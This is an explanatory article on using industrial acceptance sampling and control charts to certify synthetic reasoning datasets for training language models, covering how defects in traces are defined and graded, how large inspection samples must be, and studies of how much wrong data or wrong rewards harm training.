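# Acceptance sampling for certifying synthetic reasoning data

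## Synthetic reasoning data and the idea of judging a batch by a sample

Synthetic reasoning data consists of worked solutions that language models write and developers use to train other language models. Each item, or trace, contains a problem in mathematics, programming or science, a step-by-step solution and a final answer. Developers produce millions of traces, far more than anyone can read, and some are wrong. Acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control, addresses a similar problem. An inspector draws a random sample from a batch of goods, counts the defective items in it, and accepts or rejects the whole batch by a rule that the buyer and seller agreed on beforehand. Engineers in the American telephone industry developed the method in the 1920s, alongside the control chart, which is used to monitor the process that makes the batches. With both methods, a developer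 could set a limit on the share of wrong traces in a training set, then use several hundred careful checks to verify that the set stays within it.

### How developers make the data

Building synthetic reasoning data starts with problems. In *OpenThoughts*, an open project to build training data for reasoning, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) sort the sources into three kinds: questions people write, for instance on forums and in contests; questions a model makes from existing text such as web pages; and questions a model invents with little or no seed material. Where a problem comes from seems to matter less than one might expect. When they trained the same model on equal amounts of data from each source, it averaged 58.8 on mathematics tests with the best model-written mathematics problems and 58.5 with the best human-written ones. The *K2-V2* team (2025) collected more than 250 million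 distinct mathematics problems for its open language model, some of them simple arithmetic generated from templates.

A "teacher" model then attempts each problem several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ, and Guha and colleagues found that repeated attempts could enlarge a set at least sixteenfold. A verifier then decides whether each trace is right. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, distinguish three kinds of check. Programs can compare an answer, run code or check a formal proof. Other checks examine the state in which a task leaves a website or a code repository. Where no mechanical check exists, the trace is judged, often by another model. Developers usually discard what the verifier rejects, but an earlier OpenThoughts set of about a million items included 200,000 that nobody had verified.

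Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) describe the whole sequence for one large dataset in *Nemotron-Math*. They began with 175,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for competition mathematics, and 651,000 from two question-and-answer sites. They removed the problems that their teacher, the open model gpt-oss-120b, solved in more than 80% of its low-effort attempts, which left 347,000. The teacher wrote eight solutions per problem in each of six settings (three levels of effort, with and without Python), or about 16.7 million attempts if every setting ran in full. A second model compared every final answer with the expected one. They kept about 7.5 million traces.

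Du and colleagues used the majority vote of the teacher's sixteen high-effort solutions as the expected answer when the forum supplied none, or when all sixteen contradicted the forum's answer. They inspected replaced answers by hand and judged the forum's versions typically noisy or incomplete and the voted ones more reliable. That is plausible, but if most of the sixteen solutions share a mistake, it becomes the expected answer, and traces that repeat it pass. Comparing final answers also doesn't check the intermediate steps.

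Recent projects generate and check reasoning data in different ways. For *MatVerse* (2026), a model for materials science, several strong models solved problems without seeing the reference answer, and the developers kept only solutions whose final answer passed a check. For each generated problem, a teacher model wrote ten candidate solutions. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model writes small environments, each with its own verifier, that generate problems at five levels of difficulty. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses no outside teacher or known answers. One model writes solutions to questions, checks them itself and learns from the ones it approves. Because nothing outside the model has tested these traces, a separate inspection is more valuable.

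The surviving traces are used in two kinds of training. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the student model to assign a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the trace. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, minimise $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, averaged over the data, where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the solution with its answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the next token. This sum gives tokens in a false step the same weight as tokens in a sound one.

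In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions, and a verifier compares each with the stored answer or runs it against stored tests. Solutions that pass earn a reward, and training makes the student more likely to write similar ones. This uses the problem and its answer key but not the teacher's solution, so the damage comes from a wrong key, which leads the verifier to reward wrong answers.

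### From telephone parts to data records

Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, from 1917 to 1958 (American Society for Quality, *Harold F. Dodge*). He and a colleague, Harry Romig, looked for the cheapest inspection that would still protect whoever received the goods. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they used probability theory to put what they called "a definite barrier" in the path of defective material.

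Dodge and Romig (1941) later published tables for general use in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, along with definitions that are still useful. A lot is a collection of pieces from a common source, offered together for acceptance and ideally all produced under the same conditions. A random sample is one picked by chance; they imagined drawing from a thoroughly mixed bowl of numbered chips, one for each piece. The fraction defective, or error rate, is the fraction of pieces that fail the specification.

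These terms apply to traces with little change. A lot consists of traces produced from one pool of problems by one teacher and checked by one version of the verifier, and a change in any of these is a reason to start a new lot. Sampling is easier than in a factory because every trace has a row number, so a random number generator can replace the bowl. The first few hundred rows of the file would not be an adequate sample, since the file may well be ordered by source or difficulty.

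In one of the worked cases of 1941, an inspector takes 170 pieces from a lot of 1,000 and passes the lot if at most two are defective. A lot with 3% defective has a 10% chance of passing, which is the consumer's risk. If the factory normally turns out 0.45% defective, a lot of that quality has a 4.2% chance of failing, which is the producer's risk. When a lot failed, the inspectors checked all the remaining pieces and corrected or replaced the bad ones.

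Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect, which no one can promise for the usual verifiers of reasoning. They also intended sampling for cases where some defective pieces may be accepted. If a property was vital to the product's function and inspecting every piece was feasible, sampling might not be suitable.

Dodge and Romig date their main concepts to 1924 and 1927, earlier than the Second World War bullet testing that NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives as the method's origin. Bullets still show clearly why sampling is needed, because the test destroys the bullet and an army that tested them all would have none left to use. The war also changed the method. *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*, from a textbook on quality control, reports that the Army Ordnance tables of 1942 assumed a continuing stream of lots from each supplier. If a supplier's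 quality fell below the agreed level, inspection tightened, more lots were sent back, and the supplier bore the cost.

The military standard MIL-STD-105 grew out of the wartime tables. It went through five versions between 1950 and 1989, and the US military cancelled it in 1995 (Vandenbemden, 2024, *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*). Its international counterpart is ISO 2859-1. The third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), is dated January 2026 and replaces the 1999 edition. ("By attributes" means that the inspector sorts items into good and bad rather than measuring them.) But in April, Vandenbemden (2026) wrote in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that ISO's editors had introduced errors that still needed correction before publication.

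The main new feature is skip-lot inspection, which lets a producer with a consistently good record qualify to have some randomly selected lots skip inspection. The new edition also replaces the printed operating characteristic curves, which plot a plan's chance of accepting a lot against the lot's true error rate, with instructions for constructing them.

ISO says the purpose of the standard is to use "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to make the producer keep the average quality of the process at the agreed limit or better. The standard also limits the consumer's risk of accepting the occasional poor lot. Its scope includes "data or records", so nothing in the standard bars its use on traces.

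The pressure may not work on them. The scheme is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer with one process, and a laboratory that buys a single dataset has no next lot to inspect more strictly. Inside a laboratory, the producer and the consumer may be two teams. The scheme can still apply there, since Dodge and Romig treated one department that supplies another as a producer, and Vandenbemden notes that "supplier" in the new switching rules includes internal ones. But the producing team has to lose something when a lot is rejected. If it can simply rerun the generator and submit the result, a process that makes only bad lots, each with a 10% chance of passing, will more likely than not get one through within seven tries.

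### Three questions about a million traces

Suppose a developer offers a lot of 1,000,000 traces, with eight traces for each of 125,000 problems. The recipient is content with a lot that has 1% of its traces wrong (10,000 defects) but does not want one with 3% wrong (30,000). Because a sample can mislead, the two sides also agree to a 5% chance of rejecting a lot at 1% and a 10% chance of accepting a lot at 3%. Between those rates, the likelier outcome shifts from acceptance to rejection as the error rate rises. These figures are only illustrative and are not estimates of how many errors training can tolerate.

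People often confuse three questions about a batch of synthetic reasoning data: what its error rate is, whether it should pass, and whether the process that produced it is stable.

Estimating the error rate gives a number with a margin of error. If an expert checks 200 random traces and finds four wrong, the best estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. This interval is hard to act on because it includes both the error rate at which a batch should pass and the rate at which it should fail.

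A sampling plan gives a yes-or-no decision on whether a lot passes, with known risks, even when the estimate of its error rate is rough. According to NIST, the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide on the lot, not to estimate its quality. For the million traces, the decision takes about 390 expert checks. Passing does not show that the lot's error rate is 1%. The rate may well be 1.5% or 2%, and a report that quotes the acceptable rate as the measured one confuses the decision with an estimate.

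Stability concerns the traces that have not been made yet. Suppose the million traces took ten days to make, with 0.4% wrong on each of the first nine days and 6% on the last, after someone changed the verifier. Just under 1% of the whole lot is wrong, so it will very probably pass, as it should under the agreed terms. If nobody notices the change, 6% of the next lot will be wrong. Conversely, a process that gets 4% wrong every day is stable, but nearly all of its lots should fail. Control charts are designed to catch changes like the one on the tenth day, but they require the check results in order of production, which a single pass-or-fail verdict does not preserve.

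### What dataset makers have done in practice

Makers of language datasets have seldom kept even the first two questions apart, judging by the largest study of their practices. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 publications that introduced text datasets and records how each managed quality. Its list of datasets dates from 26 November 2022, so it mostly describes human-annotated data from before the current growth in generated reasoning traces. Because the sample came from leading conferences and fairly popular datasets, the three researchers suspect that the study makes the field's quality management look better than it is.

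Among the publications with human annotation, 18% reported an error rate, and the median rate was 6%. When dataset creators inspected only part of their data, the median sample was 200 items. Klie and colleagues found no case in which anyone gave a statistical reason for the sample size. Most chose a round number such as 100 or 200, or a fixed percentage of the data. Among the 293 datasets that programs had labelled automatically, which are the most similar to generated traces, only 16 had any human validation. Ten reported an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6%.

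A sample of 200 is too small for the million traces. Under a rule that allows up to four defects in 200, a lot with 1% defects would fail about 5% of the time, as agreed, but a lot with 3% defects would pass 28% of the time, well above the agreed maximum of 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 items for estimating an error rate, based on the width of the confidence interval when about 5% of the items are wrong. A sample of 500 is also enough for this decision, but it would be far too small if the limits were 0.1% and 0.3%.

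Klie and colleagues' cautionary example is TACRED, a dataset for teaching programs to recognise relations between entities such as people and organisations in text. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later checked the whole dataset and found 23.9% of it wrong. Sample size cannot explain the gap, although Klie and colleagues take it as a lesson in the importance of large enough samples. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, give or take 15, and the makers found around 20. Either the sample was not random or the two teams defined errors differently, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem.

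## What counts as a defect in a reasoning trace

The two error rates for TACRED, 6.7% and 23.9%, may come from different definitions of an error. Reasoning traces leave even more room for such differences, because the problem, the steps and the answer can each be wrong separately. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three leading models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately in each of the 237 traces. The final answer was wrong in 83 traces, and another 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. The error rate is therefore 35% if only wrong answers count as errors and 45% if false steps also count.

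The producer and recipient of a lot have to settle such cases before anyone inspects a trace. *CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026) counts a causal reasoning example as defective if its answer is wrong, if its written reasoning does not derive the right answer, or if its text does not determine an answer. A wrong reference answer and a false statement of the problem's difficulty are also faults, but they need separate treatment.

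### Five faults in one small problem

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20%, to £40, and the problem asks for the old price. The answer is £50, since 40 / 0.8 = 50.

One trace adds 20% of £40 back on and answers £48 instead of £50. Nobody will dispute that this final answer is wrong, provided the definition specifies which forms count as the same answer (such as "50" and "£50.00").

In another trace, the model calculates 20% of £40 as £10, adds this to £40 and answers £50. The answer is right, but 20% of £40 is £8, so the step is invalid. Checking only final answers would miss this error, as it would miss those in all 24 physics traces with a right answer and a false step. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, exploring a wrong answer is not an error if every claim made is true. For example, the model might try £48, calculate that 20% off leaves £38.40, and reject that answer. A false claim made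 while exploring is an error even if the model later abandons that approach. A plausible claim does not count as false merely because it lacks a proof.

The steps in a trace can also all be true without establishing the answer. A trace might correctly work out that 20% off £40 would leave £32, then give £50 as the answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgements of 2,598 model responses to questions that require combining several facts. In 145 responses, every step was sound, but the steps pursued a different question or did not establish the submitted answer. An inspector who only looks for false steps would pass all 145, so the definition should require that the steps derive the answer, as Yu and Luo's does.

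Invalid reasoning behind right answers can be common even in program-generated data. CLadder, a dataset of causal questions, takes its answers from a program, yet Yu and Luo report that 2,766 of its 8,532 written solutions contain a line of arithmetic that is off by more than 0.05. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems of up to 15 operations, in a format that lets a program check every step. Within that range, right answers nearly always came with valid traces, but at 23 operations, 31.6% of right answers had an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

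The problem becomes ill-posed if the shop cuts the price by 20%, cuts it again, and charges £40, because the size of the second cut is missing. A trace that assumes a second cut of 20% and answers £62.50 makes no arithmetic mistake, but there is no right answer to compare it with. Real cases are harder to spot. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question on metal fatigue because its reference answer assumed a limit of 10 million load cycles, when 1 million is an equally standard choice.

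The reference answer itself can be wrong. If the file stores £48 for the original problem, the verifier rejects a sound trace that ends in £50 and passes the bad one that ends in £48. An inspector who compares traces with the stored answer won't find this fault, so an expert check has to include solving the problem from scratch. *Reasoning Core* (2026) lists many such faults in SynLogic and Reasoning Gym, two collections of programs that generate puzzles. One SynLogic program makes futoshiki, grids with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells. It picks each sign at random, regardless of the stored solution, so with the default four signs only one stored solution in 16 is expected to satisfy its puzzle. One scorer in Reasoning Gym gives full credit to any non-blank answer.

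*Reasoning Core* does not count a stored answer as a defect when other answers are also valid, because a better verifier could accept them all. This is a fair way to judge the problem itself, but several Reasoning Gym scorers accept only the stored answer. A recipient who uses those scorers unmodified should count such a problem and its scorer together as defective.

Finally, the file may describe the price problem as requiring five steps because the generator wrote a five-step solution, although one division is enough. The problem, steps and answer are all correct, but the stated difficulty is wrong.

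### Steps, traces and problems

The unit of inspection is what an inspector counts as good or bad. For reasoning data it could be the step, the trace or the problem, and error rates measured in different units are not comparable. Industrial inspectors face the same choice when they measure quality as either the percentage of bad items or the number of faults per 100 items. ISO 2859-1 provides for both, and *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) points out that the standard's seven largest quality limits make sense only for counts of faults.

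If each of 50 steps is wrong with probability 0.2%, independently of the others, the chance that a trace contains at least one false step is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{50} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. A million such traces contain 50 million steps, of which 100,000 are false, and about 95,000 defective traces. The 0.2% looks comfortably below the 1% at which a lot should pass, but it describes steps, and this lot should fail by a wide margin. To get the share of defective traces down to 1%, the producer would need a step error rate of 0.02%, or one false step in 5,000. Length matters as much as accuracy does. With 0.2% of steps wrong, 63% of 500-step traces would contain an error.

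It is doubtful, however, that step errors are independent, because later steps build on earlier ones and one false conclusion tends to produce more. The annotation rules in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models solving altered versions of familiar puzzles, include a "cascading error" for a step that adopts an earlier step's faulty conclusion. Errors are also concentrated in hard problems. If step errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, going from 15 operations to 23 should have raised the share of invalid traces in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment by roughly half. Among traces with right answers, the share rose from almost nothing to nearly a third.

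Clustering reduces the number of defective traces for a given number of false steps. If the 100,000 false steps were grouped five to a trace, only 20,000 traces would be defective, or 2% of the lot. At the extremes, 2,000 traces could be wrong in every step, or 100,000 traces could be wrong in one step each. With a step error rate of 0.2%, anywhere from 0.2% to 10% of traces could therefore be defective, and the textbook 9.5% is close to the top of that range.

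A simpler rule treats the whole trace as the unit and counts it as defective if it contains any false step. The inspector can then stop reading at the first one. Yeadon and colleagues recorded only the first false step because deciding which error did the most damage would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

Some faults belong to the problem and affect every trace written for it. In the lot of a million traces, 1,250 ill-posed problems out of 125,000 would produce 10,000 defective traces, which is the entire acceptable 1%. Those defects come in groups of eight with a common cause, so an inspector should record which problem each trace answers along with the verdict on the trace.

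### Audits that kept the parts separate

In *Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built synthetic programming tasks for the X-Coder family of models. Several models wrote candidate programs for each task, and the most common output on each test input became the expected output. The candidate that did best on the resulting tests became the reference solution, subject to a further comparison on held-out tests. The team calls this dual verification.

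A random sample of 150 tasks from the training set was checked by hand against three yes-or-no criteria. The task was well defined in 90.0% of cases, and the reference solution and the expected test outputs were each correct in 87.3%. So 19 of the 150 reference solutions (12.7%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 19%. Even the low end of that interval is well above the 3% defect rate at which the lot of a million traces should fail.

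Keeping the criteria separate helped Wu and colleagues trace 94% of the wrong expected outputs to a single mechanical fault. Some tasks asked for a function without specifying standard input and output, and their tests ended up with blank expected outputs. The team added a simple filter for this pattern before assembling the final training set, so the 12.7% describes the data before filtering. They did not report how many of the wrong reference solutions the filter would also remove.

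The three percentages also don't determine the share of tasks with at least one fault, which could be anywhere from 12.7%, if the faults overlapped as much as possible, to about 35%, if they never overlapped. A recipient who wants to make one accept-or-reject decision needs to know whether each task has any fault. An inspector can easily record this during the inspection, but nobody can work it out from the published rates.

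Wu and colleagues warn against treating dual verification as certification that a solution is correct. The audit supports this warning, since all 19 wrong solutions had passed dual verification.

The reasons in a dataset can be wrong much more often than the answers. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark rather than mathematical training data. It is based on ten people's long conversations with an AI companion, and each of its 1,533 test items has a reference reply and model-written reasons for it. A model that had no part in building the items checked the reasons given for where the relevant information was. It flagged 395 of them (26%), most often for a false claim that something was missing from recent messages. The team read 40 of the flagged items and confirmed 34, and found nothing wrong in 50 unflagged ones. They conclude that close to a fifth of these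 reasons are wrong. A check of the replies found fault with only 7 of the 1,533.

The comparison somewhat favours the replies because, by the team's account, all its counts were made after it had rewritten 19 replies and removed unsupported parts from 129 more. A later stage also checked the evidence against the conversation, which limited the reasons' influence on the replies. Still, a developer who trained a model to imitate the whole record would be training it on the faulty reasons as well as the good replies.

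### Exact answers, false depth

Answers are easiest to certify in logic problems, because a program can prove them. But *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) shows that the stated difficulty of such a problem can still be false. Generators usually set the difficulty by "planting" a proof, which means picking a proof with, say, five steps and presenting its premises as the problem. This guarantees that five steps are enough, but a shorter proof may exist.

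Suppose a generator plants a three-step proof that Rex is mortal: Rex is a dog, dogs are mammals, mammals are animals, and animals are mortal. It then adds the sentence "all dogs are mortal" as a distraction. The answer is still right and the planted proof is still valid, but the answer can now be proved in one step.

Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if it occurs in every possible proof under a stated set of inference rules. They test this by removing the step and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In 400 problems with a stated depth of five from FLD×2, a training dataset, the smallest proof took 3.08 steps on average, and only 2.08 steps were mandatory. In 300 depth-five problems from ProofWriter, the averages were 5.05 and 4.74, so nearly all of the stated depth was necessary. The datasets differ because depth in ProofWriter is that of a problem's shallowest proof,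 while depth in FLD×2 is the length of whatever proof its generator built into the problem.

The team found no wrong answers in either dataset. An automated solver agreed with all 455 FLD×2 labels tested, and the team re-derived all 11,376 of ProofWriter's true-or-false answers. A certificate for the answers would therefore be correct for FLD×2, but a buyer who read "depth five" as five necessary steps would still be misled. Length can be misleading in the same way. In ProverQA, another logic dataset, 54% of solutions to hard problems cite more premises than the conclusion needs, compared with 8% for easy problems.

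A small part of the gap arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general rule to a particular individual as a step, and Juran and colleagues do not. Without such steps, the claimed depth is 4.35 instead of 5. The figures also leave out the 35% of depth-five FLD×2 problems that Juran and colleagues' rules cannot derive. A richer set of rules would not justify the stated depth, though, because allowing more rules can only make more steps avoidable. A problem with no mandatory steps isn't necessarily easy, because it may have two unrelated proofs of ten steps each. A specification for difficulty should therefore state both the rules and the measure it uses, such as the size of the smallest proof or the number of mandatory steps.

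### Grading defects by severity

Manufacturers usually sort defects into three classes by severity, as MIL-STD-105 did. A critical defect, such as a faulty brake, is likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product. A major defect is likely to make the product fail or become much less usable for its purpose. A minor defect, such as a scratched casing, departs from the specification but has little effect on use. Each class has its own limit, and a lot must meet all three to pass. In consumer goods, a common choice is to allow no critical defects in the sample and to set limits of 2.5% for major defects and 4% for minor ones.

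Reasoning data could use the same scheme, because its faults differ just as widely. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sort the faults in Humanity's Last Exam into 19 categories, from redundant steps to incorrect answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, likewise separate steps that are wrong in themselves from solutions that omit necessary steps or pile up superfluous ones. A single error rate over all of these would equate long-windedness with a wrong answer. One possible grading is the following, with limits that are only illustrative:

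| Class | Faults | Acceptable rate | Rejectable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Wrong reference answer or broken scorer in data for reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Major | Wrong final answer; ill-posed problem; false step that the trace does not withdraw; steps that do not derive the answer | 1% | 3% |
| Minor | False step that the trace itself withdraws; redundant steps; false statement of difficulty | 5% | 10% |

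A defect's class depends on how the data will be used. A wrong reference answer is critical in reinforcement learning because the verifier applies it to every new attempt. If a developer only trains a model to imitate the traces, a wrong reference beside a sound trace does little harm, and a trace that repeats the wrong answer already counts as a major defect. False difficulty is major if the recipient is paying for hard problems. On present evidence, it can remain minor for general training. When Juran and colleagues balanced their training sets for other features, the number of mandatory steps made little difference to how well small models reasoned.

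The treatment of false steps is the weakest part of the proposal. It grades a false step by whether the trace explicitly retracts it, so some harmless steps count as major defects. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how reasoning traces fit together, most false steps play no part in deriving the final answer. That finding seems to favour grading each step by its effect on the answer, but Yeadon and colleagues avoided that judgement as unreliable, and an explicit retraction is easier to identify.

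Setting separate limits for each class also raises the producer's risk. If a lot is exactly at the acceptable rate in all three classes and each test has a 5% chance of rejecting it, at least one test will reject it about 14% of the time, assuming the results are independent. To keep the producer's overall risk at 5%, the two sides would have to set the risk for each class below 2%.

### When experts disagree

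Experts may disagree about whether a step is valid, which would make the "true" error rate depend on who does the checking. A pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues partly supports this. Six annotators marked the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but they named the same step as the first false one only 43% of the time.

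The best way to define a defect is to measure agreement first and base the definition on what experts can agree on, as Yeadon and colleagues did. Their pilot form also asked about each trace's coherence and type of error, but they dropped both questions because annotators gave nearly every trace the same coherence score and used mostly two of the error types. Annotators agreed poorly on the location of the first false step, but this does little harm because an acceptance decision doesn't depend on it.

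Agreement of 86% is still too low for limits of 1% and 3%. Two experts who disagree on one trace in seven could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same lot. Those problems were unusually hard, though, and almost half of the traces contained errors. Chu and colleagues found better agreement on simpler questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.99 for the correctness of answers and 0.73 for the soundness of steps. Even so, a third person had to settle some disagreement or inconsistency in 32% of the responses.

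When defects are rare, raw percentages can also make agreement look much better than it is. Two inspectors who each flag 2% of traces at random will agree on about 96%. A pilot should therefore report a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and include plenty of suspect traces, such as those the verifier rejected or those where repeated attempts gave different answers. During the real inspection, a second expert can check part of the sample. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a dataset of graded proofs in which two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions from 0 to 7, and the team flagged any pair of grades more than one point apart.

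Reviewers will be unable to decide whether some traces are defective. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even after expert review and attempts at repair. Training problems are usually easier, but if just 5% of a sample of 390 traces stayed undecided, the way those 20 or so traces are counted could determine whether the lot passes. The producer and recipient should agree beforehand on how to count them. Counting them as defects protects the recipient and gives the producer a reason to leave out problems that nobody can check.

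The inspector's written instructions need the same care as the definition. Behnam and colleagues found that the first instructions for their audit misdescribed one kind of reply and did not cover another situation. The auditing model flagged major problems in 952 of 1,533 items under those instructions, and in 633 of 1,530 after the team corrected them. Most of the drop was in complaints about the wording of reasons. A change of that size would reverse the verdict on many lots, so both sides should agree on the final instructions before drawing the sample and keep a copy with the result.

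## How many errors training can tolerate

The 1% acceptable rate and 3% rejectable rate for the million traces are only illustrations. A real limit should depend on how much wrong traces harm a model trained on them, and researchers disagree about this. Some conclude that training tolerates errors well, because they trained good models with 40% of the rewards inverted. Others found that models did worse even at the lowest error rates they tried, and conclude that no rate is safe.

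Imitation and reinforcement learning need separate evidence, because wrong text does the damage in one and wrong rewards do it in the other.

### Imitating wrong traces

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained small models on wrong solutions on purpose. Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open model, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and the team sorted them by final answer. They then trained smaller models on human-written solutions, on model-written ones with wrong answers, or on model-written ones with right answers. These are some of the resulting test scores, in percent:

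| Test | Student | Human-written | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | Gemma-2-2B | none exist | 16 | 36 |

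Training on wrong model-written traces gave better results than training on correct human-written ones wherever both existed. But the two sets differ in authorship as well as correctness, and authorship seems to explain much of the result, because student models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. When Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrased the human solutions, the 9B student's MATH-500 score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other set.

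The comparison between the two model-written sets is the most useful one for setting a limit. Replacing all the right answers with wrong ones lowered scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics competitions and programming and by 16 to 20 points on Countdown, but made almost no difference on GSM8K. These results probably understate the harm, because the set with right answers also contained a lot of flawed reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces of each kind, and found that four of the ten with right answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning, while six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems.

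The team also had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with right-answer traces in rising proportions. The 2B student scored 23% on MATH-500 after training with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. It had scored 12% before any training, so training on the three-quarters mix brought no improvement. The team did not test any share between zero and 25%, which is where any realistic limit would lie.

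Some defects do no measurable harm. Juran and colleagues tested the effect of false difficulty by dividing logic problems with planted proofs of five to nine steps into two training sets. In one set, at most three steps were mandatory, and in the other, nearly all were. The second set at first seemed better, by 11 points on one test. Most of that gain arose because a statement that contradicted the premises was more likely to contain a negation in that set, so the student could use negation as a cue. After the team balanced negation, fourteen repeat runs showed no reliable difference on any test.

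Those students learned only to label a statement as proved, contradicted or undecided, so the result may not hold for students trained to imitate long solutions. The first comparison still shows that a student can learn an unintended pattern in the data.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They inverted the rewards on randomly chosen questions, so that on these questions every wrong attempt earned a reward and every right one earned nothing. With 40% of questions inverted, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, against 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% inverted, it failed to learn. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far fewer inverted rewards. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually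 samples several attempts at each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. This study also sampled several attempts per question, but it used an older algorithm.

In a further run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model's score reached 70.21% before declining. They infer that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning the model acquired earlier. If so, MATH-500 is a poor measure of how much wrong answers harm this model, since its score could rise almost as much when the answers are ignored.

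Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and inverted the test results for all attempts at a randomly chosen share of the problems, choosing again each time a problem came up. The average score stayed within 1 point of clean training when results were inverted for up to 20% of problems, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially from 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses, with a 95% interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

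Their algebra shows why learning survives. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the comparison between its attempts. If $A$ is the correct comparison and $p$ the share of inverted groups, the average signal is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At a 20% error rate, the student still gets 60% of the signal, in the right direction. At 50%, no signal is left, which is consistent with the failure that Lv and colleagues saw.

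Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, finding no safe threshold for errors. They replaced reference answers with mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were training. They first rechecked the dataset of wrong answers that an earlier team had used and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. With the remainder, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. In the latter case, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box.

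They also tested the effect of accidental human errors. In a random sample of 600 items from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty items (62%). Five models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### How far the results conflict

The two camps disagree less in their numbers than in their conclusions. On MATH-500, Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions inverted, and Zhu and Kang's lost more than 3 with half of the keys wrong. One team calls this robust and the other destructive. Dividing each loss by the share of errors gives a rough common scale:

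| Study | Errors | Share wrong | Loss in points | Loss per 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Thoroughly flawed traces (imitation) | 25% | 5 | 0.20 |
| Lv and colleagues | Inverted rewards | 40% | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Inverted rewards | 30% | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as keys | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as keys | 100% | 9.8 | 0.10 |
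| Zhu and Kang | Accidental errors in database queries | 62% | 5.7–12.1 | 0.09–0.20 |

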